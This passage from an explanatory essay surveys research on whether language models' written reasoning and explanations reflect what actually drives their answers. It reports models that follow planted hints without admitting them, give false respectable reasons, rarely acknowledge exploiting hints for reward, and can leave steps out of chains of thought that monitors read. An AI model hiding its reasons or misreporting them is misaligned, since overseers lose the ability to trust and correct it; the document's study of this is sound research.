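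Some people think these requirements are too strict, since people also rationalise. Barez and colleagues reply that we can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, that people don't normally learn to separate what they think from what they say, and that we may inspect a model's activations in ways we may not inspect a person's thoughts.

A chain of thought can also be useful without being complete. If a model that is supposed to fix a program writes "I could just hard-code the answers to the tests", that sentence is enough to show a person monitoring it that the model had the idea. But if the model writes nothing of the kind, she can't conclude that it never had the idea.

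### Putting an error into a step

To find out whether an answer depends on a step, researchers change the step. Suppose the model has written three lines about the triangle: "c² = 25 + 144 = 169", "c = 13" and "the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30". A researcher changes the second line to "c = 16", deletes the third, and lets the model carry on. It could do so in three ways:

| The model continues | Answer | What happened |
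|---|---|---|
| "The perimeter is 5 + 12 + 16 = 33" | 33 | It followed the error |
| "The perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30" | 30 | It silently ignored the error |
| "Wait, the square root of 169 is 13, so the perimeter is 30" | 30 | It corrected the error openly |

If the model answers 33, its answer depended on the step. If it answers 30, it didn't need the original step, but it may still have used it before the edit. With the step changed, the model could work from the first line, which still says that c² is 169, or recall the triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13, which appears in many textbooks. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that language models have backup routes of this kind, so that when researchers block one route, the model uses another.

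The unexplained answer of 30 does show that the chain of thought is now incomplete, because anyone who followed the text would get 33.

The method goes back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, in which Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short, removed steps and added mistakes. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which the model still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after the researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12".

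Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran the test on a large scale (this is a different Jia). They started from questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They corrupted one step, either a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and made the model continue from there. The table shows how often each model followed the error to a wrong answer:

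| Questions | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| Exam questions on 29 or more subjects | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Before anyone interfered, Gemma got 86.5% of the school maths questions right, 74.8% of the exam questions and 57.9% of the puzzles. So the lower its original score on a set of questions, the more often it followed the error.

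The kind of error could have caused this pattern, because Jia and Mu changed numbers in school maths but inserted false statements, such as a confident assertion of the wrong option, in the other two sets. So they also tried false statements in school maths, and Gemma followed only 6.5% of them. When they changed numbers in hard multi-step arithmetic, it followed 64.5%. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explained, and the kind of error for 0.8%. Across all the questions, Gemma also followed more of the errors placed a quarter of the way through the reasoning (33.5%) than of those placed three quarters of the way through (22.5%).

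The DeepSeek model, which was trained in long written reasoning, followed few errors of any kind. This may be because it tends to check its work, rather than because it ignores what it writes. Open corrections would support this explanation, but Jia and Mu had trouble telling them from silent ones. They used another language model to classify Gemma's continuations, and the share of recoveries it classed as silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on how they worded its instructions.

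Other limits of the study affect the percentages more than the overall pattern. None of the models has more than 9 billion parameters. In a random sample of the puzzles, human readers found that Gemma had followed the error 24% of the time, while the study's own labels gave 44%. The difference arose mainly because the automatic scoring had marked some right answers wrong. The 24% is still higher than the rates the readers found for exam questions (15%) and school maths (0%). The models also hadn't written the errors themselves. A model that follows a line someone else put in its transcript may be too trusting, and might rely less on a line of its own.

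On this evidence, the claim "this step is part of how I reach the answer" is more likely to be true when the problem is hard for the model. A model that can compare 2ⁿ with n² without written steps may well write out the n = 3 case even though its answer doesn't depend on it.

### Changing a step without changing the words

Editing a reasoning step leaves a transcript that no longer makes sense, and the model may change its answer for that reason. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, avoided this by keeping the words and changing the corresponding activations instead.

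The researchers used puzzles made of invented words, so that the models couldn't answer from memory. A puzzle might say that Blick's teacher is Grunk, Grunk's landlord is Tovish, and Sarn's landlord is Pell, and then ask for the landlord of Blick's teacher. The model writes "Step 1: Grunk", then "Step 2: Tovish", and answers Tovish. In a second version, Blick's teacher is Sarn instead, so the model writes "Step 1: Sarn". The researchers then replace the activations at "Grunk" in the first version with those from "Sarn" in the second. If the model now answers Pell, although its own text still says "Grunk", then it was using what the activations at that step represented.

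Qwen3-4B's answer switched to the predicted word in 76.9% of cases. Putting the same activations at a random place in the text did this in only 11.3% of cases. Changing the fact in the puzzle itself, which should have the largest possible effect, switched the answer in only 83% of cases. So this model relied on most of the steps it wrote.

Editing the words of the same steps switched the answer in 88.2% of cases. The gap between the two methods was widest on the easiest puzzles, at 20 percentage points, and Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane recommend treating results from text editing as upper bounds. Their own figure from swapping activations could be somewhat low, because they made the swap at one layer. The layers below it still represented the original word, which the model could still use.

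The smaller Qwen3-1.7B switched its answer on 68.4% of two-step puzzles but only 29.7% of six-step puzzles. The steps mattered less as the problems got harder, which is the opposite of what Jia and Mu found. One possible reason is that nobody can solve these puzzles from memory, so even the easy ones require the steps. Another is that Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane counted only switches to the predicted word, and a weak model can make a mistake before reaching it, whereas Jia and Mu counted any wrong answer. Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79% at every length, so difficulty doesn't have one consistent effect on whether written steps matter.

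A step can also influence the answer in a way unrelated to its meaning. A triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm has an area of 30 cm² and a perimeter of 30 cm. If a model asked for the perimeter works out the area along the way, the written "30" may make it more likely to answer 30, although the area is no reason to do so. The area step would then have contributed to the answer, but a reader would misunderstand how.

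*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) examines this mismatch. It maps which earlier steps logically support each later one, then measures how much the model's predictions depend on other steps. The more an answer depended on steps that didn't support it, the less certain the model tended to be. But this dependence had little to do with whether the answer was correct, so checking answers wouldn't reveal it.

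### Deciding first and reasoning afterwards

A model might also settle on its answer before it writes anything. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues tested this in *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), using models that had to decide whether to use a tool, such as a program that looks up the weather. They trained a probe to predict the decision from the activations just before the first word of reasoning. Its score was how often it rated a random case where the model went on to use a tool above a random case where it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The probe scored above 0.90 for each of two models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on each of two sets of questions.

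They then tried to change the decisions. They averaged the activations from cases where the model used a tool, subtracted the average from cases where it didn't, and called the difference v. Adding a multiple of v to the activations,

h′ = h + αv

pushes the model towards using a tool if α is positive and away from it if α is negative. Depending on the model and the questions, this changed between 7% and 79% of decisions. A similar push based on an unrelated distinction changed none.

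The models often justified their new decisions in their reasoning. In one example, a user says "play baby Shark", and the only tool available sets the volume. Without the push, Qwen reasons that it can't play songs and tells the user so. With the push, it reasons that the user wants music and the tool is for volume, "so the correct action is to set the volume to 100". On one set of questions, the push made Qwen use a tool in 62 cases where it otherwise wouldn't have. Two AI judges agreed on how to describe its reasoning in 58 of those cases, and in 53 of the 58 they found that it had invented facts or wishes to justify the decision.

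The written reasoning may still have contributed to the decision. The push stayed on while Qwen reasoned and answered, so it could have changed the reasoning first, and the changed reasoning could then have led to the decision. In that case, "the user wants music" would be a bad reason but still part of how Qwen came to set the volume.

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) found that a model seemed to decide while it reasoned. Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and had to decide whether to speak or stay silent. A probe used to predict the model's decision before it began reasoning scored 0.664, barely better than the 0.631 of a classifier given only the words of the conversation. After the reasoning, the probe scored 0.976.

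That comparison with a classifier may explain part of the difference between the two studies. When someone asks for a song and the only tool sets the volume, anyone could guess without looking inside the model that it won't use the tool. A probe that predicts the decision may be detecting the request rather than a decision the model has already made. Esakkiraja and colleagues' main results don't include a classifier that sees only the text, so it is hard to tell how much of their probe's success came from easy questions. Their steering experiment does show that the activations in question can influence the decision.

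The tasks also differ in how much they require reasoning. With its reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B spoke up at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With reasoning on, it did so at 23.2%. The model couldn't do the task properly until it had reasoned, so there was no sensible early decision for a probe to detect.

Training also affects whether a given kind of network decides before it writes or while it writes. Mendi and Bent trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to give only its decision, with no reasoning. A probe could then read the decision from the activations at the end of the prompt with a score of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for a classifier that saw only the text.

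The probe may score highly after the reasoning just because the model has often already written something like "I should stay silent", which the probe can read from the activations. To test whether the reasoning mattered, Mendi and Bent cut it short, which changed many decisions. But replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length changed even more, so much of the effect came from disrupting the usual format. When they kept the first half of the real reasoning, the decisions moved back towards those made with the full reasoning. They conclude that the content of the reasoning had a modest but reliable influence.

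Even a model that leans towards an answer from the start may use its reasoning to decide. A chess player often sees a good move at once and then spends ten minutes checking it. If the checking could have changed her mind, it is part of how she came to play the move. In the study by Esakkiraja and colleagues, the probe's readings before and after the reasoning agreed more than 80% of the time, so the reasoning may have changed some decisions.

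### Reasoning that never reaches the page

The best general argument that a chain of thought contributes to the answer is that the model couldn't have got the answer without it. That argument is getting weaker, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied this at OpenAI. They looked at how well models solve problems without a chain of thought, and at how well models can control what their chains of thought contain. The ability to solve problems without writing improved as the underlying model's perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

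perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ log P(tokenᵢ) )

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and P(tokenᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the i-th token, given the tokens before it. A model that gave every token in the text a probability of 25% would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

This result is uncomfortable because developers try to lower perplexity when they first train a model. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that lower perplexity goes with worse monitorability, and asks all the leading companies to publish the relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done.

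Wang and colleagues found that some changes to a network's design improved reasoning without writing. One such design, the looped transformer, sends its activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token, which allows a longer calculation between written words. draganover cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. According to *astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, Astra is much better than OpenAI's earlier Sol model both at working without a chain of thought and at controlling what it writes in one. The commentary says OpenAI attributes this to the model's greater general ability rather than its design.

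None of this affects the truth of "I am now considering the case n = 3". That statement would still be true if the model could have solved the puzzle without writing out the cases and did so only because users like to see them.

But a reader can learn less from the line about where the answer came from. If a model can compare 2ⁿ with n² without writing anything, its writing out n = 3 is poor evidence that it needed to. It may have used the step anyway, but someone would have to intervene on the step to find out.

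The claim that nothing is missing is weakened more. When a task was too long for a model to do without writing, a reader could at least expect the main steps to appear in the text. The more a model can do between one word and the next, the more it can leave out and still answer correctly. Wang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling its chain of thought. Such a model could deliberately leave out a particular step, and the remaining steps would still read like a complete argument.

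## When a model explains why it made a choice

A chain of thought comes before the answer, but people often ask for an explanation afterwards. Suppose a user asks a chatbot who took a key and gives it two premises. The first is that only Anna, Ben or Carla could have taken it, and the second is that Anna and Ben were abroad when it went missing. The options are A for Anna, B for Ben and C for Carla, and the model answers C. When the user asks why, it writes, "I chose C because of the second premise."

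A model that explains why it gave an answer is making a claim about what caused that answer. The answer was already in the transcript when the explanation began, so its causes were already fixed. Writing "because of the second premise" can't give the premise an influence it didn't have, whereas writing "I am thinking of the number 36" supplied the thought that the sentence reported.

To test the claim, the user can ask what the model would have chosen without the second premise. She deletes it and runs the puzzle again, several times if the model's answers vary:

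effect of the premise = P(C | whole puzzle) − P(C | puzzle without the premise)

If the model picks C 95% of the time with the premise and 33% without it, the premise made a large difference. If it still picks C 94% of the time without the premise, something else probably produced the answer, such as a habit of choosing the last option or an earlier remark that Carla looks guilty.

This is only probable because, as with edited reasoning steps, the model may have had a backup reason, such as a third premise saying that Carla had confessed.

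The second premise also justifies the answer, whatever caused the model to give it. A user who only wants to know whether Carla took the key can check the logic and ignore the causal claim. But to decide whether to trust the model with the next puzzle, the user needs to know whether the causal claim is true.

### Planting a cause

In ordinary use nobody knows for certain why a model gave an answer, which makes its explanation hard to grade. Researchers get round this by planting a cause themselves. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with twelve openly available models that reason in writing. The experiment has four steps:

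1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases admits that the answer depended on the hint.

The first two steps are the counterfactual test. The researcher knows what the model would have answered without the hint because she has already asked it.

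The method dates from 2023, when Turpin and colleagues found that a supposed expert's suggestion could sway models that never mentioned it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to newer models and six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Models that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

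Young repeated the experiment with 498 questions and found 10,276 cases in which a written hint had changed the answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, with rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used for each token was a poor predictor of how often it acknowledged the hint.

These percentages come from a language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Young also graded the cases in a second way, which accepted any reasoning that contained telltale phrases and sent only the rest to a panel of judges. The two methods disagreed most about the professor:

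| What the hint said | Cases | Judge | Phrases first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags attached to the question list this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

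The likely explanation is that models nearly always mentioned the professor but often didn't report that the professor had influenced their answers. A model might write that the professor favours B, that it will solve the problem independently, and then arrive at B.

The wording of the hints matters too. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge applied a broader standard. So a single percentage for how often models admit their reasons means little without the details of the test.

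Users who see only the final answer learn much less than those who also see the reasoning. Young searched for keywords and found some acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) counted 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning in 55.4% of these cases, and nowhere in 11.8%.

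### Leaving a cause out

Suppose a model switches from A to B after reading that a professor favours B, and explains that B is right because copper conducts heat well. If the professor's view and the fact about copper both contributed to the switch, the explanation is true but incomplete. If only the professor's view did, the explanation is false. If the model adds that the fact about copper was its only reason, the explanation is false in both cases. In the hint experiments, all of these explanations count as failures to acknowledge the hint.

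Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that many supposedly false explanations are only incomplete. They looked at reasoning that a model had written under the influence of a hint without mentioning it. Call this R′, and call the reasoning that the model wrote without the hint R. If the hint favours B, its influence divides into two parts:

direct effect = P(B | question with hint, R) − P(B | question, R)

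indirect effect = P(B | question, R′) − P(B | question, R)

The indirect effect measures how the new reasoning affects the answer when the model can't see the hint. With the professor's hint, it was clearly different from zero for all three small models tested, on all three sets of questions, so the reasoning did affect the answer. In the copper example, the professor's hint would have led the model to think of copper, and that thought would have helped lead it to B. The explanation "I chose B because copper conducts heat well" would leave out the hint but still name a real cause.

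A hint could work this way without any obviously bad step. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a slight, mostly unstated bias builds up as the model reasons. Every sentence might be accurate while the selection of points favours B.

But the reasoning didn't always help produce the answer. When Zaman and Srivastava gave Qwen3 32B the answer in tags attached to the question, its reasoning made that answer less likely on average.

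They also offer a second argument, which is less convincing. If a model leaves out a hint only for lack of space, they reason, it should mention the hint in some other attempt. They generated 128 explanations for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k would mention the hint. With n explanations that gave the hinted answer, c of which mentioned the hint, the estimate is

1 − (n−c choose k) / (n choose k)

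For the professor's hint, Gemma 3 4B scored nearly 0.9 with 16 attempts, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its explanations of each question would also score about 0.89 with 16 attempts. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the score barely rose for some other kinds of hint, which suggests that the result isn't just luck. The score would also barely rise, though, for a hint that models almost never mention. A user who asks once gets only one explanation, which probably doesn't mention the professor.

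### Giving a different reason

Some explanations are harder to excuse as merely incomplete. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted a reason for avoiding a particular item into a model's reasoning, then later asked the model to explain its answer. Each of their 50 requests had an item that the models almost always included, such as Albert Einstein for "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century". In some runs, the inserted reason for avoiding Einstein was that pseudoscientists had misused his name. In others, it was that he was human and the model hated humans.

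Without a planted line, the three models included the expected item more than 99% of the time. The table shows how often they still included it after reading the line, and how often they gave the planted reason when asked why they had left the item out:

| Model | Included it: plausible reason | Included it: hateful reason | Admitted plausible reason | Admitted hateful reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
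| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The models usually gave a respectable reason instead of the planted one. One model said it left Einstein off the list because he overshadows other scientists who also deserve a mention. That can't be the reason, because he overshadows them just as much in the ordinary runs, where the models nearly always include him.

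The figures for admissions may be a little too low. Hao and colleagues say in one place that they asked the follow-up question only of models that had dropped the item, and in another that they asked it in all 30,000 runs with a planted line. If they asked it in all of them, some models were asked to explain why they left out someone they had in fact listed.

It is also unclear why the models gave false reasons. One model that confessed mentioned a private section of thinking that the user couldn't see, so at least that model could apparently still read the planted line. Qwen3-235B admitted the plausible reason about four times as often as the hateful one, which suggests that it could often identify the cause but was less ready to repeat a hateful one. In a case study, DeepSeek-R1's instructions said that its thinking was private, which may have encouraged it to withhold the reason. But when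 the researchers put a similar hateful line in the user's message, the model readily explained that the user had told it to leave the item out.

### Asking what would change the answer

A true explanation should help people predict what the model will do when the reason no longer applies. If the model chose Carla because Anna and Ben were abroad, it should be less sure about her once Ben turns out to have been at home. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) makes this into a test. A predictor sees the original question x, the model's answer y and a changed question x′, and guesses the model's answer to x′. It then guesses again after reading the explanation, e:

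first guess = P(x, y, x′)

second guess = P(x, y, e, x′)

If the second guesses are right more often, the explanation contains useful information about how the model decides.

The results so far are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) ran such a test with five predictors, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, and found that explanations from two Qwen models didn't help at all. After extra training, the Qwen models gave confident, specific explanations that were often wrong, which helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones. Mayne and colleagues had found a benefit earlier in 2026, and the paper suggests that different tasks may explain the difference.

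Researchers can also ask a model what change to the question would make it decide differently, then test that change. According to *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), larger models are better at naming changes that alter their decisions. When prompted with a rationale, the models suggested smaller changes that matched human judgment better but were less likely to work, so a more convincing explanation can be less accurate.

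### The reason it names and the reason that works

Freedman and Toni (2026) compared models' stated reasons with their usual behaviour in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*. They gave four families of models hundreds of choices between two options. In one version, the options were drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, adherence and durability. The model had to choose one drug and name the attribute that mattered most.

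From a set of earlier choices, Freedman and Toni estimated how much weight each model gave to each attribute. Suppose the weights are 1.5 for safety, 1.0 for efficacy and 0.6 for adherence. Drug B is one level better on safety and adherence, drug A is one level better on efficacy, and they are equally durable. The score in favour of B is

1.5 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 1.1

so the model should usually choose B, mainly because of safety. If it says that adherence mattered most, its report doesn't match its behaviour.

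The estimated weights predicted 80.4% of new choices correctly, but the model named the most influential attribute only 61.0% of the time. If the chosen drug is better on two attributes, a model that named one of them at random would be right half the time. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with the symmetry of the packaging, though, the models almost never called symmetry decisive, so they weren't naming attributes at random from the whole list.

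Some mismatches were close calls between two important attributes. The models named a different attribute 42.0% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest, and 11.0% of the time in the quarter where one stood out most clearly.

The estimated weights could be wrong, so Freedman and Toni also tested the competing reasons directly. In the example, removing safety from both descriptions changes the score to −0.4, so the model should switch to drug A. Removing adherence leaves the score at 0.5, so the model should stay with B. In 314 cases where the attribute the model named differed from the one identified by the estimated weights, removing the one identified by the weights changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the one the model named.

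So the stated reason was usually the less important of the two, but it may often have had some influence. It is hard to say how often, because the models' choices also varied when nothing important had changed. Across different orderings and repeated runs of the same problem, two choices matched only about 73% of the time.

### Preferences that nobody could guess

A model may accurately explain its choice between drugs without any self-knowledge. Most people would expect safety to matter, so the explanation could be a guess based on that common expectation. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) ruled out such guesses by giving models randomly chosen preferences.

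They invented 100 decisions, each for a different character. Macbeth, for example, was buying a condo. Each option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers drew a weight for each attribute between −100 and +100. Macbeth might want plenty of natural light and as low a ceiling as possible. He always chose the option with the higher total:

Σᵢ wᵢ oᵢ

where wᵢ is his weight for attribute i and oᵢ is how much of it the option has, on a common scale. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without ever showing them the weights.

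They then asked the models to make new choices for each character and used these choices to work out which weights the models were using. In separate conversations, they asked the models to consider a choice but report only the weights. The models couldn't infer the weights from their earlier choices, because those choices weren't in the transcript.

The reported weights correlated with the weights behind the choices at r = .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. Before the training, the same models' reports correlated with those weights at only .10 and −.01. The training didn't instil the random weights perfectly, so the models may have kept some of their ordinary preferences, which common sense could have helped them report. But they had the same common sense before the training, when their reports were almost no better than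 chance.

Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to .74 and .75. This kind of training also improved the models' reports about preferences the researchers hadn't instilled. For new characters, the correlation rose from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini. The best result the researchers know of for people in a similar task is about .80.

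These are among the best results for any kind of self-report by a language model, but they don't show how the models produced the reports. Plunkett and colleagues point out that training a model to choose low ceilings might also train it to say it prefers them, without the model examining anything. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, note that the reports may draw on stored knowledge about the model rather than on monitoring what it is doing at the time.

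The reports also differ from "I chose C because of the second premise" because they describe how a model generally makes a certain kind of decision on Macbeth's behalf. A model could correctly report that it usually avoids high ceilings and still be wrong about why it chose a particular condo, just as a woman who usually buys the cheapest wine may be wrong about why she bought last night's bottle.

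### Looking for a shared cause

If choosing low ceilings and reporting a preference for them are two separate habits, the report could stay the same when the preference changes. A grounded report depends on the state it describes. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau looked for signs of this dependence inside the models in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026).

The researchers repeated the training with models whose internals they could inspect. One version of Qwen3-32B learned to choose well before it learned to report how it chose. After 1,000 steps of training, the weights behind its choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with the weights behind its choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, though the researchers never trained it to report. Smaller models learned to choose well without learning to report, and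 the reports of the 4B and 8B models tended to be the opposite of the truth.

The preferences seemed to have moved to earlier layers during the training. Atkinson and colleagues switched off parts of what the model had learned and found that the accurate version relied on layers five or six places earlier, out of 64, than the inaccurate version did. They suspect that a preference has to be available early enough for the layers that put information into words to use it. In support of this, Qwen3-14B reported its preferences much better when the researchers trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when they trained all 40.

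They then made 32 pairs of models, each consisting of one accurate reporter and one inaccurate reporter that had learned to choose equally well for the same new character. The knowledge of this character was in a small add-on to each model. For every part of the add-on, they estimated how much it contributed to choosing and how much to reporting. They compared these two lists of contributions, a and b, using

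similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when the patterns match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. In the accurate models, choosing and reporting both relied most heavily on layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, reporting still relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49.

To check that the shared parts mattered, the researchers switched on only the parts most important for one task and measured how much of the add-on's effect on the other task returned. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect.

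This is evidence that some self-reports share a cause with the behaviour they describe. The two groups' scores overlapped, so the score can't yet be used to check an individual model. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be right without its report depending on its preference. In the main comparison, they built every accurate reporter on the version with 3,000 steps of training and every inaccurate one on the version with 1,000, so some of the difference could come from the longer training itself.

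### Acting on a reason afterwards

Stating a false reason for a choice can make it a real reason for a model's later choices. Suppose a model chooses a flat because it is quiet but tells the user that it chose the flat for its high ceilings. The user then offers a quiet flat with low ceilings and a noisy one with high ceilings. The model's earlier explanation is still in the transcript, and the model picks the noisy flat to be consistent with it. If it keeps choosing this way, "High ceilings matter most to me" becomes a fair description of its choices for the rest of the conversation.

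But the explanation of the first choice is still false. To find out why the model chose the first flat, a researcher would offer it the original pair again with that flat's ceilings lowered. Let X be the transcript up to the original choice, and X′ the same transcript with lower ceilings. The effect of the ceilings on that choice is

P(first flat | X) − P(first flat | X′)

The explanation isn't in either transcript, because the model hadn't written it yet. Nothing the model says or does afterwards can change the result. If the researcher leaves the explanation in and asks the model to choose again, the model may well choose because of the ceilings, but that is a new choice. Similarly, a woman who took a job for its short commute, but told everyone it was for the pension, may end up staying for the pension even though that isn't why she took the job.

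A model can also state its reason first, as in "High ceilings matter most, so I choose the first flat." The reason can then affect the choice, but, like any other written step, it may not. For example, the model might have chosen the first flat anyway because it is quiet.

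## When a model says a thought has been planted in it

Researchers can test a model's explanation of a choice by planting a hint in its prompt, but the model can find the hint by rereading the transcript. Concept injection changes the model's activations and leaves the text as it was. If the model then reports the planted concept, it can't have read about the concept in the transcript.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used this method on nine models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. To plant the concept of bread, for example, the researcher does the following:

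1. Ask the model "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at one layer, just before the reply begins.
2. Do the same with many other words and subtract their average, which leaves a pattern particular to bread.
3. In a new conversation, tell the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its network and do so on half of all trials. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
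4. Add a multiple of the bread pattern to the activations at that layer while the model reads the question and writes its reply.
5. Run the same conversation again without adding anything.

In symbols, the pattern is

v = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

where a is the recorded activations. Esakkiraja and colleagues added a pattern in the same way to push a model towards using a tool, but they watched what the model did, whereas Lindsey asked what it noticed.

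The pattern can also stand for something other than a single word. Lindsey made a pattern by comparing a prompt in capital letters with an ordinary one. When Lindsey put this pattern into Claude Opus 4.1, the model said it noticed an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting.

### "I am thinking about love"

Lindsey also imagines a simpler test. Suppose researchers stimulate a model in a way that pushes it to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It begins "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would. Say that "love" would normally have a 1% chance of coming next. If the stimulation raises the word's score by 6, then at a temperature of 1 its odds grow by a factor of e⁶, or about 403, from 1:99 to 403:99. That is a probability of about 80%, so the model will probably write "I am thinking about love".

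The report is accurate, because a pattern for love is active. It also depends on that pattern, since injecting a pattern for bread instead would have made the sentence end in "bread". "I am thinking of the number 36" could be true without depending on a pattern in this way, because the number could come from a random draw. The sentence about love also contains the word "love", so the containment argument makes it true in the weak sense with or without an injection.

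But the model may not have recognised anything about itself before it finished the sentence. The planted thought may only have made one word more likely, which could also have led the model to complete "My favourite film is about" with that word.

Lindsey proposes four criteria for a self-report that shows what the paper calls introspective awareness. The first is accuracy, meaning the description must be true. The second is grounding, meaning the description must depend causally on the state it describes. If a model says it is a transformer because its developers trained it to say so, the statement is accurate but not grounded.

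The third criterion, internality, requires that this dependence not run through the model's own output. If a model has written three paragraphs about love, it can infer from the transcript that it is thinking about love, and so can anyone else. The last criterion, metacognitive representation, requires the model to have registered the fact about its own state before or while reporting it, so that the report isn't the first place where that fact appears. "I am thinking about love" can meet the first three criteria and still fail this one.

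"Do you notice an unexpected thought?" is a better question because a pattern for love makes the model more likely to say "love", not "yes". To answer correctly, the model has to say yes when the pattern is there and no when it isn't, so something in the network has to detect that the pattern is out of place. Lindsey accepts that this is only indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation, and that the model may be detecting only that something is unusual.

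Answering "yes" doesn't make the answer true either. The answer is wrong on a trial without an injection, so control trials can expose a model that says "yes" regardless. But if the model adds "and it's about love", that statement can again be true just because the injection made the word "love" more likely.

### One time in five

Lindsey ran the main test with 50 randomly chosen words. A trial counted as a success only if the model replied coherently, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never claimed to detect one. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which is still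 far below 20%.

The rule about order enforces internality, meaning that the model's report can't depend on reading its own output. In one trial with an injection in a late layer, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote that its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", stopped, and then reported a thought about amphitheaters. By then it could have noticed the stray word in its own reply.

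In the opposite kind of failure, a model denied detecting a concept that had affected its words. After an injection of "ocean", it said that it detected nothing and added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. When the injection was too strong, models wrote garbled text or lost track of who they were, as when one wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it.

To check whether an injection simply makes a model more inclined to say yes, Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer is no. Injections didn't make it say yes more often. Opus 4.1 might also have claimed to detect a thought because that let it talk about the concept. Another version of the prompt therefore invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and it still detected 18% of 50 injections.

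The results depended on the prompt's explanation of the experiment. When Lindsey left it out and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 answered yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% with one. But only 2 of the 50 replies under injection suggested that it had detected the injected concept.

Even the successful replies contained much that nobody has checked. In one, Opus 4.1 compared the injection of "algorithms" to someone switching on a light in a dark room full of tools. The experiment confirms that the model detected something and named it correctly, but not that the comparison describes anything.

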